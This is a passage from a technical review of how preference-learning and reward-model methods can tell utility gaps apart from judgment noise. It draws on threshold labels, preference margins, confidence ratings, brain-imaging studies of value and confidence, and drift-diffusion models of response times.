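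Even plentiful data on every pair would not show that the noise belongs to a particular option. Suppose three options have independent errors with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The differences between these errors have variances of 2, 5 and 5. Three errors that all have a variance of 4 give the same difference variances if the first two have a correlation of 0.75 and the other correlations are 0.375. So one ambiguous option among clear ones can produce the same choice probabilities as three equally ambiguous options, two of which resemble each other. Thurstone's Case III rules out the second explanation by assuming that the correlations are zero. Tsai's *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment* examines which noise structures are equivalent when each person judges several pairs, and what constraints an analyst must add.

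### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to collect judgments of single responses as well. They fix two quality levels, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and for each response they use two yes-or-no labels that record whether it reaches each level. If the utility of a response follows a normal distribution with mean $r$ and spread $s$, the probability that it reaches level $\tau_k$ is

$$p_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right).$$

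Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ turns each probability into a number of standard deviations, $z_k = (r - \tau_k)/s$. Subtracting $z_2$ from $z_1$ eliminates the mean, which leaves an equation for the spread. The mean then follows:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

The denominator is never zero, because a response always has a lower chance of reaching the higher level.

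For example, put the thresholds at 0 and 1, and suppose that people prefer A to B 60% of the time and C to D 60% of the time. The comparisons alone do not distinguish the two pairs, but the threshold answers do:

| Response | Reaches 0 | Reaches 1 | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.6% | 54.0% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.2 |
| B | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
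| C | 88.5% | 21.2% | 1.20 | −0.80 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 80.2% | 12.5% | 0.85 | −1.15 | 0.5 | 0.425 |

For A, the difference between $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 0.5, so the spread is 1/0.5 = 2 and the mean is 0 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The gap between A and B is 0.7, four times the gap of 0.175 between C and D. The noise is also four times as large, so the choice shares are equal.

The distance between the thresholds serves as the missing unit. This works across prompts only if people apply the same standards to all of them, so that "good enough" means the same for a poem as for a tax question. It also requires the utility and its noise to be the same when people grade one response as when they compare two.

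When the noise is large, small sampling errors can noticeably change the estimates. Among 100 judgments of A, about 19% would fall between the thresholds, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If that share came out 4 points too low because too many judgments reached the upper threshold, the estimated spread would be 2.5 instead of 2 and the estimated mean 1.5 instead of 1.2. Fang and colleagues point out that thresholds set too close together give nearly redundant answers, while extreme thresholds give answers that are almost all yes or almost all no.

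The solution also depends on the normal distribution. Two thresholds sort responses into three ordered grades, like a survey in which people call themselves "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that when two groups differ in variance, a transformation of the underlying scale can reverse which group is happier on average. The same can happen to A and C. Replacing every utility $U$ with $-e^{-U}$ preserves the order of all utilities, and if the thresholds are moved accordingly, every comparison and every threshold answer stays the same. But the mean of A becomes −2.23 and the mean of C becomes −0.62, so C is now the better response. The new scale stretches the bottom of the old one, so the step from −1 to 0 becomes 1.72, while the step from 0 to 1 becomes 0.63. This would suit someone who minds terrible answers much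 more than they enjoy excellent ones. They would prefer C because A's wide spread makes it terrible fairly often.

In a simulation with known means and spreads, Fang and colleagues' method recovered both. It also improved reward models in experiments with real preference data, but those experiments had no threshold answers from people. Instead, Fang and colleagues scored each response with an existing reward model or a language model acting as judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each source scored a response only once, so the labels don't show how much opinions of that response vary. A spread fitted to these labels may partly measure how hard it is to predict the scorer's grade from the text, rather than the noise in people's answers.

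### Margins as a yardstick

Khorasani and colleagues investigate whether preference strength can supply the unit instead. A developer might convert "slightly better", "better" and "much better" into margins of 1, 2 and 3 units of utility. Each comparison then has the score $t = (\Delta - m)/q$, where $\Delta$ is the utility gap, $m$ is the margin and $q$ is the prompt's noise scale. Without the margin, doubling every gap and $q$ would leave every score unchanged. A known margin can prevent this because it does not double with them.

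Their theorem gives the exact condition. Suppose one knows the scores and margins of several comparisons for one prompt. These determine $q$ and the gaps if and only if it is impossible to give each response a number $h$ such that every margin equals the preferred response's $h$ minus the rejected response's $h$. If such numbers exist, one can multiply $q$ by any positive $a$ and replace each reward $r$ with $ar + (1-a)h$. The score is then

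$$\frac{a\Delta + (1-a)m - m}{aq} = \frac{a(\Delta - m)}{aq} = \frac{\Delta - m}{q},$$

the same as before. A single comparison between two different responses never meets the condition, because one can set $h$ to $m$ for the preferred response and 0 for the other.

Three responses can be enough. Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $a$ beats $c$, with true gaps of 1, 2 and 3 and a noise scale of 2. The table gives the scores for two sets of margins:

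| Comparison | True gap | Score if all margins are 1 | Score if margins are 1, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ over $c$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ over $c$ | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

Whatever the rewards are, the gap between $a$ and $b$ plus the gap between $b$ and $c$ minus the gap between $a$ and $c$ is zero. Combining the scores in the same way therefore removes the gaps and leaves only margins:

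$$t_{ab} + t_{bc} - t_{ac} = -\frac{m_{ab} + m_{bc} - m_{ac}}{q}.$$

If all the margins are 1, the left side is −0.5 and the right side is $-1/q$, so $q$ must be 2. Multiplying each score by 2 and adding the margin recovers the gaps of 1, 2 and 3. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, both sides are zero for every $q$. For example, a noise scale of 4 with gaps of 1, 3 and 4 produces the same scores as a noise scale of 2 with gaps of 1, 2 and 3.

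The method can determine the noise scale only if the margins don't add up the way utility gaps do. They would always add up if strength grades were perfectly proportional to the gaps. The developer's margins must also be right, since doubling all of them while keeping the scores the same would double the estimated noise scale. If the margins nearly add up, small errors in the scores cause large errors in the estimate. With margins of 1, 1 and 1.9, the combined score in the example is −0.05, and measuring it as −0.025 would double the estimate of $q$.

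Real datasets almost never meet the condition. Khorasani and colleagues checked the training data they had drawn from two public collections of graded comparisons, leaving out ties and the one case in each where a response was compared with itself:

| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 6,766 | 36,299 |
| Prompts | 6,765 | 22,756 |
| Prompts with only one distinct pair | 6,764 | 22,112 |
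| Prompts that meet the condition | 0 | 12 |

In 11 of the 12 prompts, the same pair appears with different strength grades, and only one prompt has a loop of comparisons like the triangle. Even these 12 prompts are not enough to determine their noise scales, because the theorem requires known scores and the data contain only winners and grades.

Khorasani and colleagues therefore train one small network to predict the noise scale from features of the prompt, instead of estimating a separate scale for each prompt. They keep the network's output between 0.5 and 2 and fix the geometric mean at 1. The learned scale improved their language models, but they show that it can differ between prompts even when the noise does not. In one example, two prompts have identical data, yet raising one scale and lowering the other still reduces the fitting loss. In another, two prompts differ only in how much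 their response lengths vary, and the one with more variable lengths gets the larger scale.

### Other information that can break the tie

Decision confidence may not help separate a small gap from a large noise, because even perfectly accurate confidence depends only on the ratio of the two. It can replace a choice share when each question is asked only once, but it adds no information when that share is already known. Value certainty is more promising because people can express it in units of value. For example, a diner who would pay somewhere between $10 and $14 for a dish has given a spread in dollars. Using this spread as a noise scale assumes that the same uncertainty affects the diner's choices.

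When the same person makes the same choice many times, an analyst can distinguish hesitation from disagreement between people, but still learns only the ratio of the preference gap to the noise for that person. If the person instead states the value of the same option several times, the variation between answers gives the noise in units of value. This again assumes that people value options in the same way when pricing them and when choosing between them. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines choices and valuations from the same people. One of its analyses assumes that preference differences and noise are independent and normally distributed. In that analysis, the estimated share choosing the safe option looked largely consistent with stable preferences when the estimate used only the population's mean preference, but often looked inconsistent when it also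 used each person's own stated valuation.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that response times can replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. Suppose the momentary gap between A and B is +1 on 60% of occasions and −2 on the other 40%. A wins 60% of the time, yet its average utility is 0.2 lower than B's. If larger momentary gaps produce faster answers, choices of B will be quicker than choices of A, which hints that the more frequent winner may not have the higher average utility. Comparing noise scales between pairs also requires assuming that gap and speed are related in the same way for every pair, which is doubtful for text. In this model, more noise means larger momentary gaps and thus faster answers, but a reader searching two long responses for a hidden mistake is likely to be slow.

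Finally, comparisons can share features. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make the reward a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, and let the annotator's precision (the inverse of the noise scale) depend on characteristics such as age:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Lambda\Big(\big[\psi_0(x) + \gamma^\top \psi(x)\big]\,\theta^\top\big[\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big]\Big).$$

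Here $x$ describes the annotator, $\phi$, $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known features, and $\theta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights to be estimated. Without the term $\psi_0$, doubling $\gamma$ and halving $\theta$ would leave every probability unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore require that $\psi_0$ not be zero everywhere. The estimated terms must also be unable to reproduce $\psi_0$. For example, if $\psi$ already includes a constant, setting $\psi_0$ to 1 would not remove this ambiguity.

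The more demanding assumption is that annotators share the same rewards and differ only in precision. Suppose younger annotators choose A over B 60% of the time and older ones 88%. The log-odds are 0.4 and 2, so under the model the older annotators are five times as precise, though they might instead care five times as much about the difference. The assumption can be partly tested, because it implies that the ratio of the two groups' log-odds is five for every pair. If the ratio is five for factual questions and one for poems, the groups differ in more than their overall level of noise. But even if it is five for every pair, the older annotators may just have stronger preferences.

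## Laboratory and brain-imaging experiments on confidence and value

Choice shares depend only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise scale. Psychologists can learn more by asking people to value each option separately, for example by bidding money for it, and then to choose between pairs. If the stated values are a fair measure of latent utility, plotting how often people choose an option against how much more they said it was worth gives an S-shaped curve whose slope is the inverse of the noise scale, in units of stated value. The obvious test of a confidence-based model is to compare the curve for confident choices with the curve for unsure ones.

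### Confident choices follow stated values more closely

De Martino, Fleming and colleagues ran this test with snacks in *Confidence in value-based choice* (2013). Volunteers fasted for four hours, then made 340 choices between pairs of snacks in a brain scanner, seeing each pair twice. After each choice, they used a slider to rate their confidence that it was the right one for them. After the scan, they bid between £0 and £3 for each snack, under auction rules designed to make honest bids the best strategy, and rated their confidence in each bid. They then had to stay for an hour and could eat only the snack they had bought, if any.

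Among the 20 people in the analysis, the curve was steeper for confident choices than for unsure ones (p < 0.0001). Letting decision confidence change the effect of the value difference, much as a confidence-based noise scale would, significantly improved the fit for 19 of them. However, the sample leaned toward orderly responders. The analysis left out eight volunteers, three because their choices were too erratic for a reliable fit, one because the confidence ratings hardly varied, and four because they moved too much in the scanner.

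The size of the value difference, as measured by bids, explained an average of only 17.7% of the variance in a person's confidence ratings. Lower confidence also predicted changes of mind, even after De Martino and colleagues accounted for the value difference. People reversed 14.7% of their choices when they saw the same pair again. On a scale from 0 to 500, their initial confidence averaged 211 for the choices they later reversed and 340 for those they repeated.

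In *Evidence or Confidence*, Lee, Daunizeau and Pezzulo (2023) found the same pattern in pooled data from 155 people in three earlier studies. They split each person's choices at that person's median confidence. The average slope was 6.6 for the less confident half and 15.0 for the more confident half. At face value, these slopes mean the noise scale was about 2.3 times as large for unsure choices. If people chose the higher-rated option 73% of the time when unsure, they would choose it 91% of the time when confident, given the same rating difference.

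### Steeper curves without less noise

Lee and colleagues suggest that judgments seem noisier when people feel unsure simply because most low-confidence choices are hard and most high-confidence choices are easy. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because the curves already take the rated difference into account. If the ratings were exact and the noise constant, easier pairs would just lie further along the same curve.

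The explanation works better if confidence depends on how the comparison turned out on that particular occasion. Suppose a person's momentary impression of the utility gap follows a normal distribution around the true gap, with a standard deviation of 1. The person picks whichever option seems better at that moment, and feels confident if it seems better by more than 1 unit. The table shows how often this person would pick the option that is truly better:

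| True gap | All choices | Confident choices | Unsure choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 61% |
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 80% |

The noise is the same in every choice, but the curve is much steeper for the confident ones because splitting the choices by confidence sorts them by how the noise happened to fall. The worse option seldom seems better by a wide margin, so most mistakes end up in the unsure group. With a gap of 0.5, the log-odds are 1.53 for confident choices and 0.46 for unsure ones, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the unsure choices were 3.3 times as noisy.

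De Martino and colleagues explain their own results in much the same way. In their simulation, evidence for each snack builds up until one total reaches a threshold, and confidence is the distance between the two totals at that moment. Confident choices in the simulation had a steeper curve even though the noise level was constant.

In the pooled data, confidence seems to depend on the occasion. When people chose the option they had rated higher, their confidence rose with the rating difference (an average correlation of 0.37). When they chose the option they had rated lower, their confidence fell slightly as the difference grew (−0.10). If confidence reflected only how easy a pair was, it should have risen in both cases. The momentary-impression model explains the reversal, because it takes a large error to make a much worse option seem better, and an even larger one to make it seem better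 by a wide margin.

### When the correction works anyway

Surprisingly, dividing by a confidence-based noise scale can be the right correction even when the noise is constant. Suppose people report exactly how much better the chosen option seemed, and call this amount $c$. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the momentary impressions. The better option seems better by $c$ with a probability density proportional to $e^{-(c-\Delta)^2/2\sigma^2}$, and the worse option seems better by $c$ with one proportional to $e^{-(c+\Delta)^2/2\sigma^2}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a choice with confidence $c$ is correct:

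$$\frac{e^{-(c-\Delta)^2/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-(c+\Delta)^2/2\sigma^2}} = e^{2c\Delta/\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{correct} \mid c) = \Lambda\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2/(2c)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale of $\sigma^2/(2c)$. With a true gap of 0.5 and $\sigma = 1$, people are right 55% of the time when $c$ is 0.2 and 88% of the time when $c$ is 2. An analyst who divides each gap by this noise scale will recover the true gap, even though no comparison was noisier than any other.

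The same reports would also measure preference strength. If the analyst counts $c$ as positive when the person chose A and negative when they chose B, its average over many comparisons is the utility gap between A and B. In this model, confidence is a noisy measurement of that gap, so the analyst doesn't need to decide whether it measures noise or preference.

Both uses depend on people reporting their momentary impression in consistent units. If they instead report how close the two options usually seem, dividing by a confidence-based noise scale counts small gaps twice.

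There is some evidence that people do this to a degree. De Martino and colleagues compared the two confidence ratings each person gave to the same pair. For 19 of the 20 people, the ratings were correlated even after accounting for the difference in bids. Some pairs therefore reliably made people less confident than the difference in their bids would suggest.

Such pairs may be hard to compare, like the phone plans with severe trade-offs, in which case a larger noise scale is appropriate. But the bids may also have been inaccurate. If someone bid £1 for one snack and £1.50 for another but liked them almost equally, they would feel unsure both times they chose between them and might well reverse their choice. Inaccurate bids would also make the curve steeper for confident choices, because they would exaggerate the gap mainly in pairs where the person felt unsure. The experiment measured each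 snack's value only once, so it cannot easily distinguish inaccurate bids from noisy comparisons.

### Certainty about each option

Value certainty avoids one of these problems because people report it for each option separately, so it cannot depend on the noise that happened to occur in a particular choice. If people's choices follow their value ratings more closely when they are certain about the options' values, that is better evidence of lower noise.

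Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, first tested whether people rate items more consistently when they say they are sure. They asked 37 students to rate pictures of 200 snacks and to say after each rating how sure they were. Each snack appeared three times, and the students were not told beforehand that snacks would repeat. For the 26 students who did the task properly, the median correlation between a snack's average certainty and the variance of its three ratings was −0.245, so ratings were somewhat more consistent when students said they were surer.

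The true relationship could be stronger, since three ratings give only a rough estimate of a variance. But the rating scale may have produced some of the correlation. In a second experiment, people were most certain about snacks they rated very high or very low, and ratings near the end of a slider have less room to vary.

That second experiment tested whether value certainty predicts more consistent choices. Lee and Coricelli recruited 50 people online, excluded six, and used the first group's ratings to form 100 pairs of similarly popular snacks. The slope of choices against rating differences was 0.077 for pairs with lower value certainty and 0.119 for the rest. This increase of more than half could be due to chance (p = 0.108), but Lee and Coricelli still list a positive effect on consistency among the findings in their discussion.

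The snack experiment in the scanner points to a small effect at most. De Martino and colleagues compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards good fit and penalizes extra parameters. They regard a difference of 5 points as strong evidence. Adding people's average confidence in their two bids to a model based on bids alone improved the score by about 18 points, while adding decision confidence instead improved it by about 215. Much of the larger improvement may come from the sorting of mistakes described above.

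An experiment with three options found no effect of certainty on how consistently people chose. In *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025), 46 people rated 300 snacks and then chose a favorite from each of 100 sets of three. They showed their uncertainty about each rating by widening a bar to cover the range where their true rating might lie. The estimated effect of a set's average certainty on consistency was −0.02 (p = 0.848) in about 4,500 choices. Averaging over three snacks could hide an effect if certainty about the best two matters more than certainty about the third. The paper also suggests that certainty may matter less when there are more than two options.

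Value certainty seems to matter more when people are still learning what the options are worth. In a common experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn from the payouts which is better. As they see more payouts, they become surer of each machine's average, and their choices follow their estimates more closely. This fits a noise scale that shrinks as value certainty grows, although practice could have the same effect. People also have good reason to try both machines early on, so choosing the one that looks worse isn't necessarily a mistake.

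People in these experiments can be confident in a choice while still unsure of both payouts. Suppose a person's beliefs about the average payouts of machines A and B follow normal distributions with means $m_A$ and $m_B$ and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$. The probability that A is better is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right).$$

If the means are 9 and 1 and both standard deviations are 2, the person has only a rough idea of each payout, yet the probability that machine A is better is over 99%. People's confidence in their decisions in such tasks mostly follows this probability, but it also tends to rise with their general certainty about the payouts, even when they have chosen the worse machine.

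### Certainty can change the winner

A noise scale only affects how reliably people choose the better option, but value certainty can also affect which option they prefer. After accounting for the ratings, Lee and Coricelli found that people tended to favor the option whose value they said they were surer of. This effect was about a ninth as strong as that of the ratings, with both measured in standard deviations.

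Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They asked 30 people to imagine having crashed on a desert island and to rate how useful various objects would be for lighting a fire or anchoring a boat. When they later chose between pairs of objects, participants tended to favor the one whose usefulness they had been less sure about.

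The difference may be due to the task, since liking a snack differs from judging whether a chair would burn well. In either case, a model that uses certainty only in the noise scale would miss the effect and might fold it into the utility estimates. The model needs a certainty term in the numerator, alongside the utility gap, to represent the effect. A study with repeated choices could then estimate the two roles of certainty separately.

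### Value and confidence in the same part of the brain

Brain imaging might help show what confidence measures. Functional MRI (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag nerve cell activity by several seconds. Researchers look for regions where this signal rises and falls with a quantity such as the value of an offer. Many studies have linked value to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the front of the brain.

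In the snack experiment, activity in the vmPFC rose with the size of the value difference and with the part of decision confidence that the value difference did not predict. De Martino and colleagues concluded that confidence arises from the comparison of values in this region. Activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex varied with confidence but not with the value difference. The two regions were more strongly connected when people were confident, especially in people whose confidence best distinguished consistent choices from inconsistent ones.

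From this, they suggest that the second region reads out confidence so that people can report it. They acknowledge that confidence might arise elsewhere in the brain and reach the vmPFC afterward, which fMRI is too slow to rule out. In their simulations, a noisier readout brought the curves for confident and unsure choices closer together without changing overall accuracy. If this is right, two annotators could be equally reliable even though one's confidence ratings are much more useful than the other's. A single rule for converting confidence into a noise scale would then be wrong for at least one of them.

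Later studies mostly calculated confidence instead of asking for it. Lebreton and colleagues (2015) used the square of an item's value as their measure, because people tend to be most confident about things they value very highly or very little. Shapiro and Grafton (2020) report in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that Lebreton and colleagues showed the vmPFC tracks this squared value even when nobody asks for a confidence rating. Participants in the Lebreton study rated single items, so the measure is closer to certainty about an item's value than to confidence in a choice between two options.

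The largest of these studies is a reanalysis of a shared dataset known as NARPS, the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study. Bobadilla-Suarez, Guest and Love (2020), in *Subjective value and decision entropy are jointly encoded by aligned gradients across the human brain*, analyzed 104 people who accepted or rejected gambles with equal chances of winning one amount and losing another. They estimated each gamble's value to each person and the probability $p$ that the person would accept it. Their measure of confidence was

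$$p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is −1 when $p$ is 50%, about −0.47 when $p$ is 10% or 90%, and 0 when the answer is certain.

Value and this measure of confidence had closely matching effects across the brain. Activity rose with both in the vmPFC and fell with both higher up on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Within the area that includes the vmPFC, places that responded more strongly to one also tended to do so to the other, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.38 across the whole brain. Confidence had a stronger effect than value in the vmPFC, although researchers usually consider this a value region.

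The calculated measure is somewhat related to how sure people feel. The participants could accept or reject each gamble "strongly" or "weakly", and the measure averaged −0.20 for strong answers and −0.55 for weak ones. In a separate study of 28 people who did rate their confidence, the measure's average correlation with the ratings was 0.45.

Shapiro and Grafton looked at when activity in the vmPFC rises with value and when it rises with confidence. They offered 28 people between $0.01 and $1.50 to accept an electric shock of varying strength. Each of the 189 offers stayed on the screen for about 4.5 seconds before the participants could answer. During this time, vmPFC activity rose with the value of the offer but not with confidence, which the researchers calculated as the square of the value. While participants answered and saw their answer confirmed, activity rose with confidence but not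 with value.

Rejected offers provide the clearest evidence that confidence and value are separate signals. People are surest about rejecting the worst offers, so among rejected offers, confidence rises as value falls. In the answering phase, part of the vmPFC was more active for confident rejections than for hesitant ones. The order of the two signals might differ in ordinary decisions, because the experiment forced people to consider each offer before responding.

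### What shared encoding leaves open

These results do not show that confidence measures noise. In the gamble and shock experiments, the researchers calculated confidence from a choice model with a single noise scale for each person. This measure can distinguish close decisions from clear ones, but it always gives two offers with the same estimated value the same confidence, even if one is much harder for the person to judge.

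The snack experiment used confidence ratings and removed the part that the value difference could predict. The remaining variation in confidence could reflect noisier comparisons, inaccurate bids, or the momentary impressions described above. Each would produce brain activity that follows confidence after accounting for the bids. To tell them apart, a study would need to change how hard a comparison is while keeping the utility gap fixed, for example by presenting the same information less clearly.

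Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues interpret the shared signals as a measure of how desirable a decision is overall, with confidence being desirable in itself. If the brain combines confidence with value, confidence ratings might partly reflect how attractive the options are, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to turn those ratings into a noise scale.

### Attractive options raise confidence

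In *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Hoven, Brunner and colleagues (2022) demonstrated such a bias in a task with correct answers. Participants saw two striped patches and chose the one with the higher contrast. After choosing, they learned whether they could win points for being right, lose points for being wrong, or neither, and then rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Because the stakes appeared after the choice, they could not affect its accuracy.

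Among 32 people, confidence was about 1.6 percentage points higher when they could win points than when they could lose them. The difference is small, but Hoven and colleagues note that this was the fourth independent replication, and that the bias also occurs when people learn from rewards. Confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all conditions.

The brain signal changed far more than the ratings did. In the 30 participants with scans, vmPFC activity rose with confidence in all conditions while people were choosing. Once the stakes appeared, it rose with confidence only when people could win points, not when they could lose points or had nothing at stake. The ratings remained just as informative, so people can apparently give useful confidence ratings without this signal, and its strength is a poor guide to how reliable an answer is.

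A similar bias may affect preferences. In the three-option snack experiment, people were more confident when all the snacks in a set were more attractive, even if the differences between them were the same. Confidence was about 3 points higher out of 100 when all three ratings were higher by a tenth of the scale, and about 5 points higher when the gap between the best two snacks was wider by the same amount. In the same analysis, more attractive sets did not lead to significantly more consistent choices (p = 0.302), but they did in a simpler analysis that left out value certainty, so attractive snacks may also be somewhat easier to compare.

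The chosen option seems to influence confidence more than the rejected one. Lee and Coricelli found that people were more confident in a choice when they were surer of the chosen snack's value, whereas certainty about the rejected snack had no significant effect. This differs from the noise formula $\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}$, in which uncertainty about either option adds to the noise. Brain imaging shows a similar imbalance. In *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* (2023), activity in the vmPFC rose with the learned value of the chosen option, but the value of the unchosen option produced no significant clusters in the prefrontal regions.

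A small example shows what this could do to a confidence-based model. Suppose there are two pairs of options, one attractive and one unattractive, each with a utility gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1. People choose the better option 73% of the time in both pairs, but they feel more confident about the attractive pair. The developer therefore gives it a noise scale of 0.8 and the unattractive pair one of 1.25:

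| Pair | True gap | True noise scale | Assigned noise scale | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unattractive | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The model underestimates the difference between the attractive options and overestimates the difference between the unattractive ones. At these fitted differences, it also assigns about 2.4 times as much Fisher information to each comparison of the attractive pair as to each comparison of the unattractive pair, although both pairs are equally informative.

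One possible remedy is to estimate how confidence rises with the overall attractiveness of the options and subtract that effect before setting the noise scale. But this would overcorrect if people compare attractive options more reliably. Confidence ratings alone cannot show whether they do, so testing this requires repeated choices between pairs with similar utility gaps but different overall attractiveness.

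## Response times as evidence of how clear a preference is

Confidence ratings take extra effort to collect, but any computer can record how long a person took to choose. Suppose that in each of two pairs, 73% of people choose the more popular option, but they answer one pair four times as fast as the other. The pairs must then differ in some way that the choices alone don't show. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, offers an explanation.

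### Evidence that builds up to a barrier

In this model, a person who compares A with B keeps a running total of the evidence. The total starts at zero and moves toward A at an average rate called the drift, which equals the utility gap $\Delta$. Random fluctuations push it in both directions, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ over one unit of time. The person picks A when the total reaches a barrier at $+a$, and B when it reaches $-a$. A more cautious person has a higher barrier.

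The probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Lambda\!\left(\frac{2a\Delta}{\sigma^2}\right) = \Lambda\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2/2a}\right).$$

If we ignore the response times, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale of $\sigma^2/2a$. The noise scale can therefore be large because the evidence fluctuates a lot or because the person stops early. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) makes a similar point about experiments in which people learn from rewards, where a person's apparent sensitivity to reward in a plain choice model is proportional to their caution.

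### Getting both the gap and the noise

Set the barrier to 1 and code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The code then equals the running total at the moment of choice. The fluctuations average out to zero, so the average final total is the drift multiplied by the average time. This gives

$$\text{mean choice} = \Delta \times \text{mean time}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}}.$$

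Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, obtain the same result from the model's formulas for $\sigma = 1$, where the mean choice is $\tanh\Delta$ and the mean time is $\tanh(\Delta)/\Delta$. The first two rows of the table check it for drifts of 0.5 and 2:

| Drift | $\sigma$ | A wins | Mean choice | Mean time | Choice ÷ time | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
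| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.462 | 0.924 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.964 | 0.482 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 0.462 | 0.231 | 2 | 2 |

The derivation never used $\sigma$, so the ratio gives the right gap even when the noise differs between pairs. People in the third row make the same choices as in the first but answer four times as fast. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives a gap of 2. The log-odds of a 73% share are 1, so dividing the gap by the log-odds gives a noise scale of 2. Choices alone could not have separated the gap from the noise scale. Response times can, because a barrier that is the same for every pair gives all the gaps a common unit.

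Response times also distinguish a near-tie from a noisy comparison. With a gap of 0.125 and $\sigma = 1$, A wins 56% of the time and the average answer takes 0.99 units of time. With a gap of 0.5 and $\sigma = 2$, A wins equally often, but the average answer takes only 0.25 units because larger fluctuations bring the total to a barrier sooner.

### What can go wrong

This method fails if caution varies. Halving the drift, $\sigma$ and the barrier in the third row gives a drift of 1, $\sigma = 1$ and a barrier of 0.5. This changes only the unit of evidence, so the choices and times stay exactly the same. A fast 73% majority could therefore come from a large gap and noisy evidence, or from a smaller gap and less careful people.

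*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) instead fixes the noise and treats the barrier as unknown. Choices then determine the drift multiplied by the barrier, and the ratio of mean choice to mean time determines the drift divided by the barrier. In the example, the product is 0.5 and the quotient is 2, so the drift is 1 and the barrier is 0.5. An analyst can estimate the noise by assuming a constant barrier, or the barrier by assuming constant noise, but can't estimate both from the same data.

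Recorded times also include the time people spend reading the options before they start to weigh them, which makes every gap look smaller. If reading adds 0.5 units to each time in the first two rows, the estimated drifts fall from 0.5 and 2 to 0.32 and 0.98. The distortion is worse if reading time varies between pairs. If the pair with a drift of 2 consists of long texts that take 1.5 units to read, while the other pair takes almost no time to read, the estimates are 0.49 and 0.5, so the clear preference looks slightly weaker than the weak one.

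The method also assumes that the drift equals the utility gap. A serious mistake buried in a long answer may create a large gap, but readers find the evidence slowly. If a gap of 2 produces a drift of only 0.5, people's choices and response times will follow the same pattern as for an obvious gap of 0.5.

### A result that doesn't assume a noise distribution

Conclusions about preferences can depend heavily on assumptions about noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Buschena and Zilberman (2000), who analyzed one dataset of risky choices in two ways. Alternatives to expected utility theory outperformed it when the analysis assumed equal noise, but not when it assumed unequal noise.

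Alós-Ferrer and colleagues instead assume only that larger momentary gaps produce faster answers. Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to A, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the shares of A choices and B choices that people make within time $t$. They prove that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if

$$(1-p)\,F_B(t) \le p\,F_A(t) \quad\text{for every } t.$$

The condition requires that, by any given response time, A has been chosen at least as often as B. Answers faster than a given time are those with a momentary gap above a certain size. Gaps above any given size therefore favor A at least as often as they favor B, so the average gap cannot favor B.

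Suppose A wins 60 of 100 choices. If 10 of the A choices and 15 of the B choices take less than two seconds, the condition fails, and the majority for A doesn't establish which option is preferred, since the people who chose B may have cared more. If the numbers are 20 and 15, the condition holds at two seconds, but it must also hold at every other time. In the basic drift-diffusion model, people take equally long on average to choose either option in a given pair, so the condition holds whenever A wins at least half the time.

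A second theorem is more useful when the noise varies. It assumes that the noise is symmetric but allows it to differ across pairs. The momentary gap then exceeds twice the true gap with probability $1-p$, the same probability with which it falls below zero. Choices made when the gap is that large are the fastest choices of the better option, and they make up a fraction $(1-p)/p$ of all choices of that option. The response time at that percentile is therefore how long people take when the momentary gap is exactly twice the true gap, however noisy the comparison is.

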